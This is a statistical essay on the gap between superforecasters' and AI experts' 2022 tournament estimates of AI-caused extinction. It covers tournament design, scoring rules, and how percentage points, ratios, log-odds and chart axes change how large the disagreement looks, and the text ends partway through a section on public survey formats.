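# How large the gap between superforecasters and experts on AI extinction risk really is

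## The 2022 tournament that produced the 0.38% and 3% estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group led by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, brought together superforecasters and specialists in possible threats to humanity to estimate how likely various disasters were over the coming decades. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that artificial intelligence would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave a 3% chance. The experts' figure is 2.6 percentage points higher, or about eight times as large. It is unclear which comparison, if either, conveys how much the two groups disagree.

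Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the study in 2025 as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. A working paper of more than 750 pages preceded it in July 2023.

### Reading the two numbers

Human extinction can happen only once, so forecasters can't calculate its probability by counting past cases. Their estimates are degrees of belief, which express how strongly they expect it to happen. An estimate of 3% means a forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at about 1 in 33, and 0.38% means about 1 in 263.

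Both headline figures are medians, meaning the middle answer when a group's answers are put in order. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 5% and 30%, the median is 0.4%, although the average is a little over 7%. If the last person had answered 90%, the median would still be 0.4%. A median therefore doesn't show how far the other answers are from it or how unsure each person felt. In the XPT, the answers within each group ranged over several powers of ten.

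Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20% chance of rain means odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4. For rare events, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so a probability of 3% corresponds to odds of 0.031.

### Who the forecasters were

Tetlock had identified the superforecasters in earlier tournaments, some of which the US government funded. Karger said in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that over a year or two they had given very accurate answers to questions such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether protests would break out in a certain country. Nobody has a comparable record on questions that run to 2100.

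Two analysts selected the experts from a pool of applicants, judging them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The institute summarised the results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), where commenters pointed to passages in the full report that bear on how representative the experts were. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The organisers cautioned that the experts who signed up were not a representative sample, so the 3% is the median answer of these volunteers and should not be read as the view of AI researchers in general.

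The tournament had 169 volunteers, a total that the institute repeats in its later review of the forecasts, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Published summaries divide them into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the raw data contain answers to the AI extinction question from 88 superforecasters. Most likely, the summaries swapped the two figures, and 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an independent reanalysis, reports 163 answers to the same question. Subtracting the 88 from superforecasters leaves 75 from experts, which is also consistent with a pool of 80 experts.

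Only 29 of those 75 came from AI experts. The others came from specialists in nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. The 3% is therefore the fifteenth of 29 answers ranked by size, and the 0.38% is midway between the 44th and 45th of 88.

### What the organisers asked

For the AI extinction question, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world population below 5,000 by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from mild harm to human extinction.

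The threshold is very demanding, because a fall from about eight billion people to below 5,000 means that fewer than one in 1.6 million survives. Several teams of forecasters based their case for a low probability on this. They argued that isolated peoples and the inhabitants of remote islands or deserts would be hard to reach, and that an AI system would have little reason to pursue them. The definition excludes futures in which AI kills half of humanity, or takes permanent control but leaves most people alive. A forecaster could think either of these quite likely and still give a low probability of extinction.

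The organisers asked separately about AI catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimates for 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. They also asked about extinction from any cause, for which the medians were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts from all fields together. These last two figures are easy to mistake for the AI extinction estimates, as Karger himself does later in the same interview when quoting from memory.

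### How the stages and the rewards worked

The XPT had four stages. In the first, each participant made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. In the second, the organisers put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters and experts on teams with other experts, and let them discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third, they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other directly. In the last, each team saw what other teams had forecast and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and Karger estimated that they produced more than five million words. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, and each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on topics such as AI progress and spending on large training runs.

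Participants were also given background material on AI risk that listed seven earlier estimates and survey results, four of which were 5%. A participant with no firm view might well have settled near that figure, though the low superforecaster median suggests that many ignored it.

It is hard to pay people for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100. A few months before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Even waiting until 2100 would reveal little because, as Scott Alexander observed in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), humanity's survival would be only weak evidence for a forecast of 0.4% over one of 3%.

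A small calculation supports his point. The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If humanity survives, the forecaster who said 3% gets a penalty of 0.0009 and the one who said 0.38% gets a penalty of 0.000014. That difference is too small for any prize scheme to reward much, and if humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to receive a prize.

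For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer their predictions came to those groups' actual answers. Suppose someone privately puts AI extinction at 20% but expects the typical expert to say 3% and the typical superforecaster to say 0.4%. That person scores well by predicting 3% and 0.4%, and can still enter 20% as a personal forecast. The institute offered bonuses to participants who predicted the groups' answers accurately and wrote persuasive reasons.

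Reciprocal scoring rests on the idea that people trying to predict a well-informed group's forecasts will think hard about the evidence that group will find convincing. In an earlier randomised experiment, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under Brier scoring, but researchers could check the answers soon afterwards, so the experiment cannot establish that the method works for events eighty years away. In the XPT, superforecasters earned better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may come more from knowing each other than from understanding AI.

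### Four months of argument

Karger and colleagues report that after four months, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this held even for the most active participants. The final medians are close to the two groups' initial views.

Perhaps the discussion was not very good. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described slow written exchanges among a dozen mostly anonymous users. One had spent about ninety minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten the reasoning. Another wanted live calls to uncover the underlying assumptions. The heavy dropout among experts probably made the discussion worse.

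A follow-up in the spring of 2023 makes it less convincing that the gap existed only because the groups had not heard each other's case. The institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical work through their disagreement. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it and largely came to understand each other's arguments, yet the two sides converged very little. Karger and colleagues offer a different account of why views moved so little in the XPT. They write that this would be puzzling if participants had methodically weighed the evidence and updated their probabilities, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due in their lifetime.

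### The date on the forecasts

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Both estimates were therefore made before the public began widely using capable language models.

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, shorter-range ones whose outcomes were known by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%.

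The same review gives little support for trusting the 3% more than the 0.38%. Over all the resolved questions, which also covered energy, climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals' accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-range risk. The AI results do show that both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress over the next three years when they formed their views of 2100. But we can't infer from the scores how either group would have answered with a more accurate view of those years.

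New forecasts from the same groups on the same question would be more useful. The 2025 journal article reports the 2022 forecasts, although its date could suggest newer ones. The 2023 follow-up collected new forecasts, which were much further apart, at 25% among the worried participants and 0.1% among the sceptics. Those figures can't be used to update the XPT medians, because the organisers had picked participants who disagreed strongly, most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the question was about existential catastrophe, which included outcomes short of extinction. In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public about the course of AI.

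## The gap measured in percentage points, as a ratio and in log-odds

The three common ways to compare two probabilities are to subtract one from the other, to divide one by the other, and to compare their odds. The 2022 medians look close together or far apart depending on the method. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the two groups ended "an order of magnitude" apart, which describes the ratio. Subtracting one median from the other gives a gap of less than three percentage points.

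In the formulas below, a is the superforecasters' median written as a fraction, 0.0038, and b is the AI experts' median, 0.03.

| Scale | Formula | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gap | b − a | 2.62 points | Difference in expected deaths |
| Ratio | b ÷ a | 7.9 | Relative value of removing a fixed share of the risk |
| Odds ratio | [b ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)] | 8.1 | Strength of evidence needed to move from one estimate to the other |
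| Log-odds gap | natural logarithm of the odds ratio | 2.09 | The same strength of evidence, in units that add |

### Percentage points and expected deaths

The gap between 0.38% and 3% is 2.62 percentage points. Multiplying each estimate by the number of people at risk gives expected deaths, the average number of deaths over all the ways the century might go. For a population of eight billion, 0.38% means about 30 million expected deaths and 3% means 240 million, a gap of about 210 million. Neither figure is a predicted death toll, because in the futures the question covers, either almost everyone dies or AI extinction doesn't happen. The calculation leaves out people not yet born.

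Doctors often use the reciprocal of the difference, which they call the number needed to treat. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.0262, or about 38. Across 38 worlds like ours, the experts' estimate would imply 1.14 extinctions and the superforecasters' 0.14, a difference of one.

*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses a medical example to show why the subtraction matters. Blood-pressure drugs cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% both in patients whose risk was about 20% and in patients whose risk was 1.5%. Although the ratio is the same, doctors prevent one stroke for every 13 people they treat in the first group and one for every 167 in the second.

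Gaps in percentage points can also be added together. Suppose AI could cause extinction by either of two routes that can't both happen, and that superforecasters give them probabilities of 0.08% and 0.3% while experts give them 2% and 1%. The gaps are 1.92 and 0.7 points, which sum to the overall gap of 2.62 points. The ratios are 25 and 3.3, and they average to the overall ratio of 7.9 (3% to 0.38%) only if each is weighted by that route's share of the superforecasters' total risk.

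So percentage points are the right scale for anyone who wants to know how much more harm one estimate implies than the other.

### The ratio and the value of a safeguard

The experts' estimate is 7.9 times the superforecasters' (0.03 ÷ 0.0038). This ratio is most useful for judging a measure that would remove a fixed share of whatever risk exists. A safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk would lower the superforecasters' estimate by 0.038 percentage points, preventing about 3 million expected deaths, and the experts' by 0.3 points, preventing about 24 million. Whatever share the safeguard removed, the experts' estimate would imply 7.9 times as many deaths prevented and justify spending 7.9 times as much money.

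The ratio is close to 1 if we compare the chances of survival instead of extinction. The superforecasters' estimate implies a 99.62% chance of avoiding AI extinction, and the experts' estimate implies a 97% chance. The first is 1.027 times the second, a difference of less than 3%.

In a 1958 paper on this problem, the biostatistician Mindel Sheps asked whether to count the living or the dead. Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* that her answer depended on whether an intervention helps or harms. A polio vaccine can only help people who would otherwise catch polio. Provided it never causes the disease, the percentage fall in cases equals the share of those people it protects. Smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have lived, so the percentage fall in survivors equals the share of them it kills. Sheps therefore preferred the ratio of deaths for beneficial interventions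 and the ratio of survivors for harmful ones.

Colnet and colleagues discuss an example in which two cities force everyone to play one round of Russian roulette. Without the game, 1% of people in the first city and 5% in the second would have died during the period. With the game, 17.5% and 20.8% die. The game multiplies the risk of death by 17.5 in the first city and by about 4.2 in the second, although the gun is equally dangerous in both. In each city, the number of survivors is five-sixths of what it would have been without the game.

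Suppose a new technology would cause extinction in 1% of the futures that humanity would otherwise survive. Starting from the XPT medians, it would add 0.996 percentage points of risk to the superforecasters' estimate and 0.97 points to the experts'. Two people with these estimates would agree to within 3% about the technology's harm, though they disagreed eightfold about the safeguard's benefit.

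It is less certain that real safeguards remove the same share of the risk on both estimates. In *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which borrows Sheps's title, Huitfeldt and several colleagues derive her rule from assumptions about why treatments work in some people and not in others, and concede that the model will rarely describe reality perfectly. They assume, among other things, that people a treatment can help are equally common in high-risk and low-risk groups. The corresponding assumption for AI could easily be false. The experts' extra 2.62 points might come entirely from futures in which AI systems are so capable that the safeguard would be useless. In that case the safeguard would remove 0.038 points of risk on either estimate, and the eightfold ratio between the estimates would not affect its value.

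### Log-odds and the evidence needed to change an estimate

The superforecasters' estimate gives odds of AI extinction of 0.0038 ÷ 0.9962, or about 1 to 262. The experts' estimate gives odds of 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 1 to 32. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 8.1. The natural logarithms of the two odds are −5.57 and −3.48, a difference of 2.09.

The odds ratio is slightly larger than the plain ratio because it multiplies the ratio of the extinction probabilities by the ratio of the survival probabilities: 7.895 × 1.027 = 8.108. For rare events the second factor is close to one. Because the odds ratio includes both comparisons, the log-odds gap is the same size whether we count extinction or survival. The log-odds of survival are +5.57 and +3.48, again 2.09 apart.

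Odds are useful here because of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime manuscript published long after his death, Turing (2015) called the formula the factor principle and used it to break ciphers. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, 2025).

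A superforecaster at 0.38% would therefore need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach 3%. For example, seeing a warning sign that has a 40% chance of appearing if AI is going to cause extinction and a 5% chance if it isn't would raise 0.38% to about 3%. An expert at 3% would need equally strong evidence in the opposite direction to come down to 0.38%, and the absence of this warning sign wouldn't be enough. Its absence has a 60% chance if AI is going to cause extinction and a 95% chance if it isn't, so it would lower the expert's estimate only to 1.9%.

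We can also express the gap in bits, where one bit is enough evidence to double the odds. The gap is just over three bits, since three doublings take 0.38% to 0.76%, then 1.5%, then just under 3%. Turing used a smaller unit, the deciban, which multiplies the odds by the tenth root of ten, about 1.26. The gap between the two XPT medians is 9.1 decibans. In one of his examples, with figures he admitted were probably hopelessly inaccurate, Turing supposed that men who died of heart failure were ten times as likely as other men to have had a bedroom on the ground floor. Learning that a dead man's bedroom was on the ground floor would then be 10 decibans of evidence for heart failure, slightly more than the XPT gap.

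Measuring evidence this way has a good theoretical basis. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) recounts a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that, up to a choice of units, the weight of evidence is the only measure that meets a short list of reasonable requirements, one of which is that the weights of successive pieces of evidence add up. *Impact of model choice on LR assessment* (2015) gives a more practical reason why forensic statisticians take logarithms, which is that the scale is symmetric between the prosecution's hypothesis and the defence's, so swapping them changes only the sign.

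The groups still disagreed after four months of sharing their arguments, so the log-odds gap of 2.09 may reflect different starting beliefs or different judgements of the same evidence, rather than evidence that only one group had. Small differences of judgement would be enough to produce a gap this large. If the experts thought each of ten independent considerations favoured extinction 23% more strongly than the superforecasters did, the two groups' odds would differ by a factor of about 8 (1.23^10).

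### The same distance elsewhere on the scale

It is easier to see how much the three scales differ by starting from other probabilities and moving up by the same distance.

| Starting probability | Add 2.62 points | Multiply by 7.9 | Add 2.09 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 3% | 5.6% | 23.7% | 20% |
| 12% | 14.6% | 94.7% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 52.6% | impossible | 89% |

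The gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts is equivalent to the gap between 50% and 52.6% when measured in percentage points, and between 50% and 89% when measured in log-odds. The ratio has no equivalent at 50%, because multiplying any probability above 12.7% by 7.9 gives more than 100%. The ratio and the log-odds gap agree closely for rare events, but even starting from 12%, applying one gives a very different probability from applying the other.

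Which estimates are close together also depends on the scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects prominent AI researchers' guesses about a less precisely defined "doom". They run from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so on that scale LeCun is infinitely far from everyone else. The paper also includes an illustrative scenario for LeCun's view, with a risk of 0.01%. That is only 0.37 percentage points below the superforecasters' median, but 3.6 units below it in log-odds, which is more than the 2.09 units between the superforecasters and the AI experts. It is also slightly more than the 3.5 units between 3% and 50%, which are 47 percentage points apart.

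The choice of scale makes little difference for some recent figures. The same paper reports that in March 2026 the mean forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause. On all three scales, that is closer to the comparable 2022 XPT median for experts from all fields (6%) than to the one for superforecasters (1%). But the Metaculus figure is a mean and the XPT figures are medians, so the comparison isn't good evidence that opinion has shifted since 2022.

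### How many cases would distinguish 0.38% from 3%

We can also judge the distance between two forecasts by how much evidence we would need to tell which is better. A forecast's logarithmic (log) score is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Suppose we scored both estimates on many independent worlds comparable to ours.

If a world ended in AI extinction, the 3% forecast would gain ln(0.03 ÷ 0.0038), or 2.066, on the 0.38% forecast. If the world survived, it would lose ln(0.9962 ÷ 0.97), or 0.0267. Each number is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the running total of gains and losses is the weight of evidence for the 3% forecast over the 0.38% forecast.

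If the true probability is 3%, the experts' average gain per world is

0.03 × 2.066 − 0.97 × 0.0267 = 0.0361.

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a total of ln 20, or 3.00. Dividing 3.00 by 0.0361 gives about 83 worlds. If the true probability is 0.38%, the superforecasters' average gain is

0.9962 × 0.0267 − 0.0038 × 2.066 = 0.0187,

and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 160 worlds.

These average gains are known as Kullback–Leibler divergences. *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* explains that divergences for independent events add up, so we can multiply them by the number of worlds. They also stay the same if we count survival instead of extinction, a property that *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (2026) uses in a study of pricing. But they depend on which forecast is true. It would take longer to show that the superforecasters were right because almost all their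 evidence would come from worlds that survived, and a single extinction would cancel the evidence from about 78 surviving worlds.

The average evidence reaches 20 to 1 at 83 and 160 worlds, but the actual result would depend heavily on luck. After 83 worlds, the evidence would favour the experts by at least 20 to 1 only if three or more had ended in extinction. Even if 3% were correct, the chance of that would be 46%. There would also be an 8% chance that none had ended in extinction, in which case the evidence would favour the superforecasters by about 9 to 1.

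A stricter test would limit the chance of error in both directions. An inequality used in *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) implies that any test would need at least 87 worlds to keep both error rates at or below 5%. A simple rule that favours the experts if three or more worlds end in extinction, and the superforecasters otherwise, would need about 210. The result would depend on a handful of extinctions, which fits the paper's general argument that the real sample size for comparing forecasts of rare extremes is the number of times the extreme occurs.

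Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate over the experts'. The likelihood ratio would be 1.027, which would raise someone's confidence in the superforecasters' estimate from 50% to 50.7%.

The calculation is still useful for comparing the scales. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that for coins close to fair, the number of tosses needed to tell two of them apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between their probabilities. Reaching 20-to-1 evidence between 50% and 52.6%, the same gap in percentage points as the XPT forecasts, would take about 2,180 tosses, which makes the forecasts seem harder to tell apart than they are. The log-odds comparison makes them seem too easy to tell apart, since 50% and 89% would take only six to nine tosses. The number of observations needed to detect a fixed gap in percentage points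 or log-odds can therefore vary widely with the probabilities being compared.

### Whether one scale is correct

Several statisticians have argued that differences between small probabilities should be measured on a relative or logarithmic scale. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, objects that the Brier score depends on absolute differences. He imagines an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says it is impossible and another gives it 1 in 400. The first gets the better Brier score on average, despite ruling out something that sometimes happens. Jewson thinks this is plainly wrong and wants meteorologists to replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, such as the log score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

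The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of the XPT medians. If the true probability of AI extinction were 1.5%, the superforecasters' 0.38% would get the better average Brier score because it is closer in percentage points, but the experts' 3% would get the better average log score. The rankings differ in this way whenever the true probability is between 1.27% and 1.69%. At the upper end, which is halfway between the medians in percentage points, the Brier scores tie and 3% still gets the better log score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) found more generally that when two forecasts miss by equal amounts in opposite directions, the one that expresses more uncertainty gets the better log score.

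Jewson's example is persuasive about a forecast of zero, but neither XPT median is zero. A log-odds scale also poorly reflects what is at stake when probabilities are very small. The distance from 0.0001% to 0.00081% is 2.09 units of log-odds, the same as from 0.38% to 3%. In a population of eight billion, the first gap represents about 57,000 expected deaths and the second 210 million. Log-odds may be the best way to measure the evidence separating the two estimates in each pair, but the two disagreements are clearly not equally important for public safety.

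Medical researchers have argued just as much over which measure to report. Colnet and colleagues quote some who want odds ratios to replace plain ratios, because plain ratios depend too heavily on how common the outcome is, and others who advise against odds ratios because readers mistake them for plain ones. The choice hardly matters for the XPT medians, which give an odds ratio of 8.1 and a plain ratio of 7.9. Colnet and colleagues conclude that the simple difference is generally the easiest measure to generalize from a trial to a new population. Their Russian roulette example is an exception, because the ratio of survivors stays constant while the difference changes.

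I find the case for a single correct scale weak. Even Jewson limits his recommendation of likelihood to people who don't yet know what decisions they will have to make. He says those who can specify a decision in advance may be able to judge forecasts by how well the decision turns out. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, likewise say the choice of score should reflect the task. They suggest the log score where overconfidence could put lives at risk, as in an earthquake alarm system, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

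The original pair of probabilities is more informative than any of these summaries. The experts' estimate would be about eight times as high whether the groups said 0.38% and 3% or 0.0038% and 0.03%. Given only the gap of 2.62 points, a reader can't tell whether one group thinks extinction eight times as likely as the other does or only slightly more likely. For this reason, a medical paper on news coverage of drugs, quoted by Colnet and colleagues, asked researchers and journalists to give both absolute and relative figures.

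## How the choice of scale affects how large the gap looks to readers

Published accounts of the XPT rarely give absolute and relative figures together. Karger and colleagues give neither in the abstract of their journal article, where they write that specialists were "more pessimistic", especially about AI. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the earlier working paper, reported "large-scale disagreement". Either phrase could describe 60% against 10% as well as 3% against 0.38%.

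Words alone are especially unreliable for small risks. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (2020) describes an experiment in which some people read about side effects in words only and others in words and numbers. Those given only words made higher and less accurate estimates of the risks, especially for rare side effects. The format accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's estimates after setting aside the other factors tested.

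Other accounts of the XPT give the two percentages without comment, or round the ratio up to "around 10 times as high". The percentages are accurate, but the gap looks small to a reader who subtracts one from the other, because the difference is less than three percentage points. "Around 10 times" overstates the true ratio of 7.9 by about a quarter, and it doesn't show that both groups thought extinction unlikely.

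### Which disagreement looks largest

The Forecasting Research Institute was more careful in its announcement, writing that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms" and most similar on nuclear war. The qualification matters a great deal, at least for extinction. A commenter on the announcement compared the two groups' medians for extinction from nuclear war and found a ratio almost as large as the one for AI.

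| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Percentage-point gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |

The disagreement between superforecasters and experts about AI is more than five times as large as their disagreement about nuclear war when measured in percentage points, but only slightly larger when measured as a ratio. A journalist could accurately report either that the groups disagreed far more about AI or that they disagreed about equally on both.

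The last two rows of the table also change places depending on the scale. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode, Karger said that experts were six times as concerned as superforecasters about extinction but only about twice as concerned about catastrophe, so he called the catastrophe forecasts "maybe more similar". In percentage points, the catastrophe forecasts are less similar, with a gap of 11 points compared with 5 for extinction.

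Later in the interview, Karger used both scales for the 2023 follow-up, in which the worried participants gave 25% and the sceptics 0.1%. He called this a 250-fold difference, then said that the best short-term question the team found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. In log-odds, the effect of a one-point change depends on which group moves. Lowering the worried group's estimate from 25% to 24% would close less than 1% of the gap. Raising the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1.1%, an elevenfold increase, would close about 41% of it.

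### The gap on a chart

One of the institute's charts shows the individual AI extinction forecasts on an inverted logarithmic axis, where about half of the superforecasters form a clump near 0%. An ordinary logarithmic axis would spread small probabilities out. The clump suggests that the axis follows the logarithm of the chance of survival, which leaves the most room for probabilities close to 100%. On a chart ten centimetres tall, the distance between the two medians would depend heavily on the axis:

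| Axis | Distance between 0.38% and 3% |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the chance of survival, for risks from 0% to 99% | 0.6 mm |
| Linear, 0% to 100% | 2.6 mm |
| Logarithmic, 0.0001% to 100% | 15 mm |
| Logarithmic, 0.1% to 10% | 45 mm |
| Linear, 0% to 5% | 52 mm |

The range of the axis affects how large the gap looks as much as the type of scale does. A linear axis can make the gap almost invisible or make it fill half the page, depending on where the designer ends the axis.

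The best evidence on how people read linear and logarithmic scales comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when newspapers published charts of death counts on both. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned about 2,000 US residents to see the same death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic chart. They asked which of two six-day periods had the larger increase in deaths. Their regression results imply that about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. On a similar question about an invented infection, the figures were 92% and 10%.

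People guessing between two periods would be right about half the time, so a score of 10% means that most of the logarithmic group misread the chart in the same way. They probably took the steeper part of the line for the larger increase, but on a logarithmic axis a steeper line shows faster percentage growth. Someone who misread a logarithmic chart of the XPT medians this way would think that going from 0.38% to 3% adds as much risk as going from 3% to 24%.

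But Romano and colleagues had asked about absolute increases, which a linear chart shows directly. Logarithmic charts work better for some other tasks. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), participants found it easier to anticipate the course of an epidemic from a logarithmic chart, at least when cases were growing by around 31% per period. Changing the range of the vertical axis on the logarithmic chart didn't affect their predictions.

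Whether the choice of axis changes what people want done is much less clear. Romano and colleagues report that people shown the linear chart worried more about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed about 15 days longer, but supported the closures less strongly. These differences appear only after statistical adjustment. In the unadjusted comparison, the linear chart added about two days to the closures, which could easily be chance, and made almost no difference to support for them. The adjusted analysis also controls for how well people understood the charts. That is risky in a randomised experiment, because the charts affected understanding, and controlling for it can create differences that the charts did not cause.

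The simple comparison agrees better with a Canadian experiment from the same month. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, showed 2,500 people a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. Support for staying at home and expectations of when people would return to work were essentially the same in all three groups. The researchers warn against generalising from this, since Canadians may already have made up their minds or seen plenty of both charts. More than half gave the confinement measures the maximum score of 10. Few readers have opinions that firm about the XPT, so a chart might influence them more.

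### Relative and absolute figures in medicine

Medical researchers have tested many times how ratios affect readers. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues, combined 35 studies containing 83 comparisons. In one example, an osteoporosis drug lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%. The relative reduction is 50%, the absolute reduction is five percentage points, and the number needed to treat is 20.

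The review measures effects in standardised mean differences, which are the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers. People who saw the relative figure perceived a larger benefit than those who saw the percentage-point figure, by 0.41 of these units, and found the figure more persuasive, by 0.66. If answers follow a bell curve, 0.66 means the average person shown the relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those shown the percentage-point figure. They understood the figure no better, with a difference of 0.02 and wide uncertainty. Health professionals were as susceptible to the choice of figure as patients were.

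Readers understood the number needed to treat less well than either of the other figures, and thought the benefit was smaller when it was presented this way. They judged the benefit to be 1.15 units larger when it was presented as a relative reduction than as a number needed to treat, the biggest effect in the review.

The XPT result can be stated in all three formats. Superforecasters' estimate of the risk was 87% lower than AI experts', or 2.6 percentage points lower, or equivalent to one fewer extinction in every 38 worlds. If the medical results carry over, most readers would think the gap is largest in the first version and smallest in the last.

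*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (2023) gives an example with risks close to the superforecasters' estimate. Saying that screening reduces breast cancer deaths by 25% sounds impressive, but the same reduction amounts to one fewer death per 1,000 women, which implies a fall from about 0.4% to 0.3%.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The way a probability is written can also change how large it feels. In an experiment reported in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), people rated the same risk as higher when they saw it as "x in 100", "x in 1,000" or "1 in x" than as a percentage, by 11, 13 and 30 percentage points respectively. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024) found the "1 in x" effect outside medicine too. One explanation it considers is that readers react more emotionally to "1 in 100" because they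 can picture the single person, while a percentage is abstract.

Writing the XPT medians as 1 in 33 and 1 in 263 would therefore probably make both risks feel larger, and it might also widen the apparent gap. In the COVID-19 experiment, the formats seemed to differ less at 0.1%, the smallest risk tested. Similarly, *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, a set of experiments published in January 2026, found that frequencies raised expectations of side effects more when the side effects were common. If the same holds here, frequencies would raise the perceived risk more for 1 in 33 than for 1 in 263. The evidence for very small risks is poor, though. Participants in the 2026 experiments could answer only in whole percentages, even when the stated risk was 0.1% or 0.01%.

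### The public's answers in percentages and in odds

Format had a far greater effect when the institute asked people to give their own probability. It surveyed 912 US college graduates alongside the XPT, and their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

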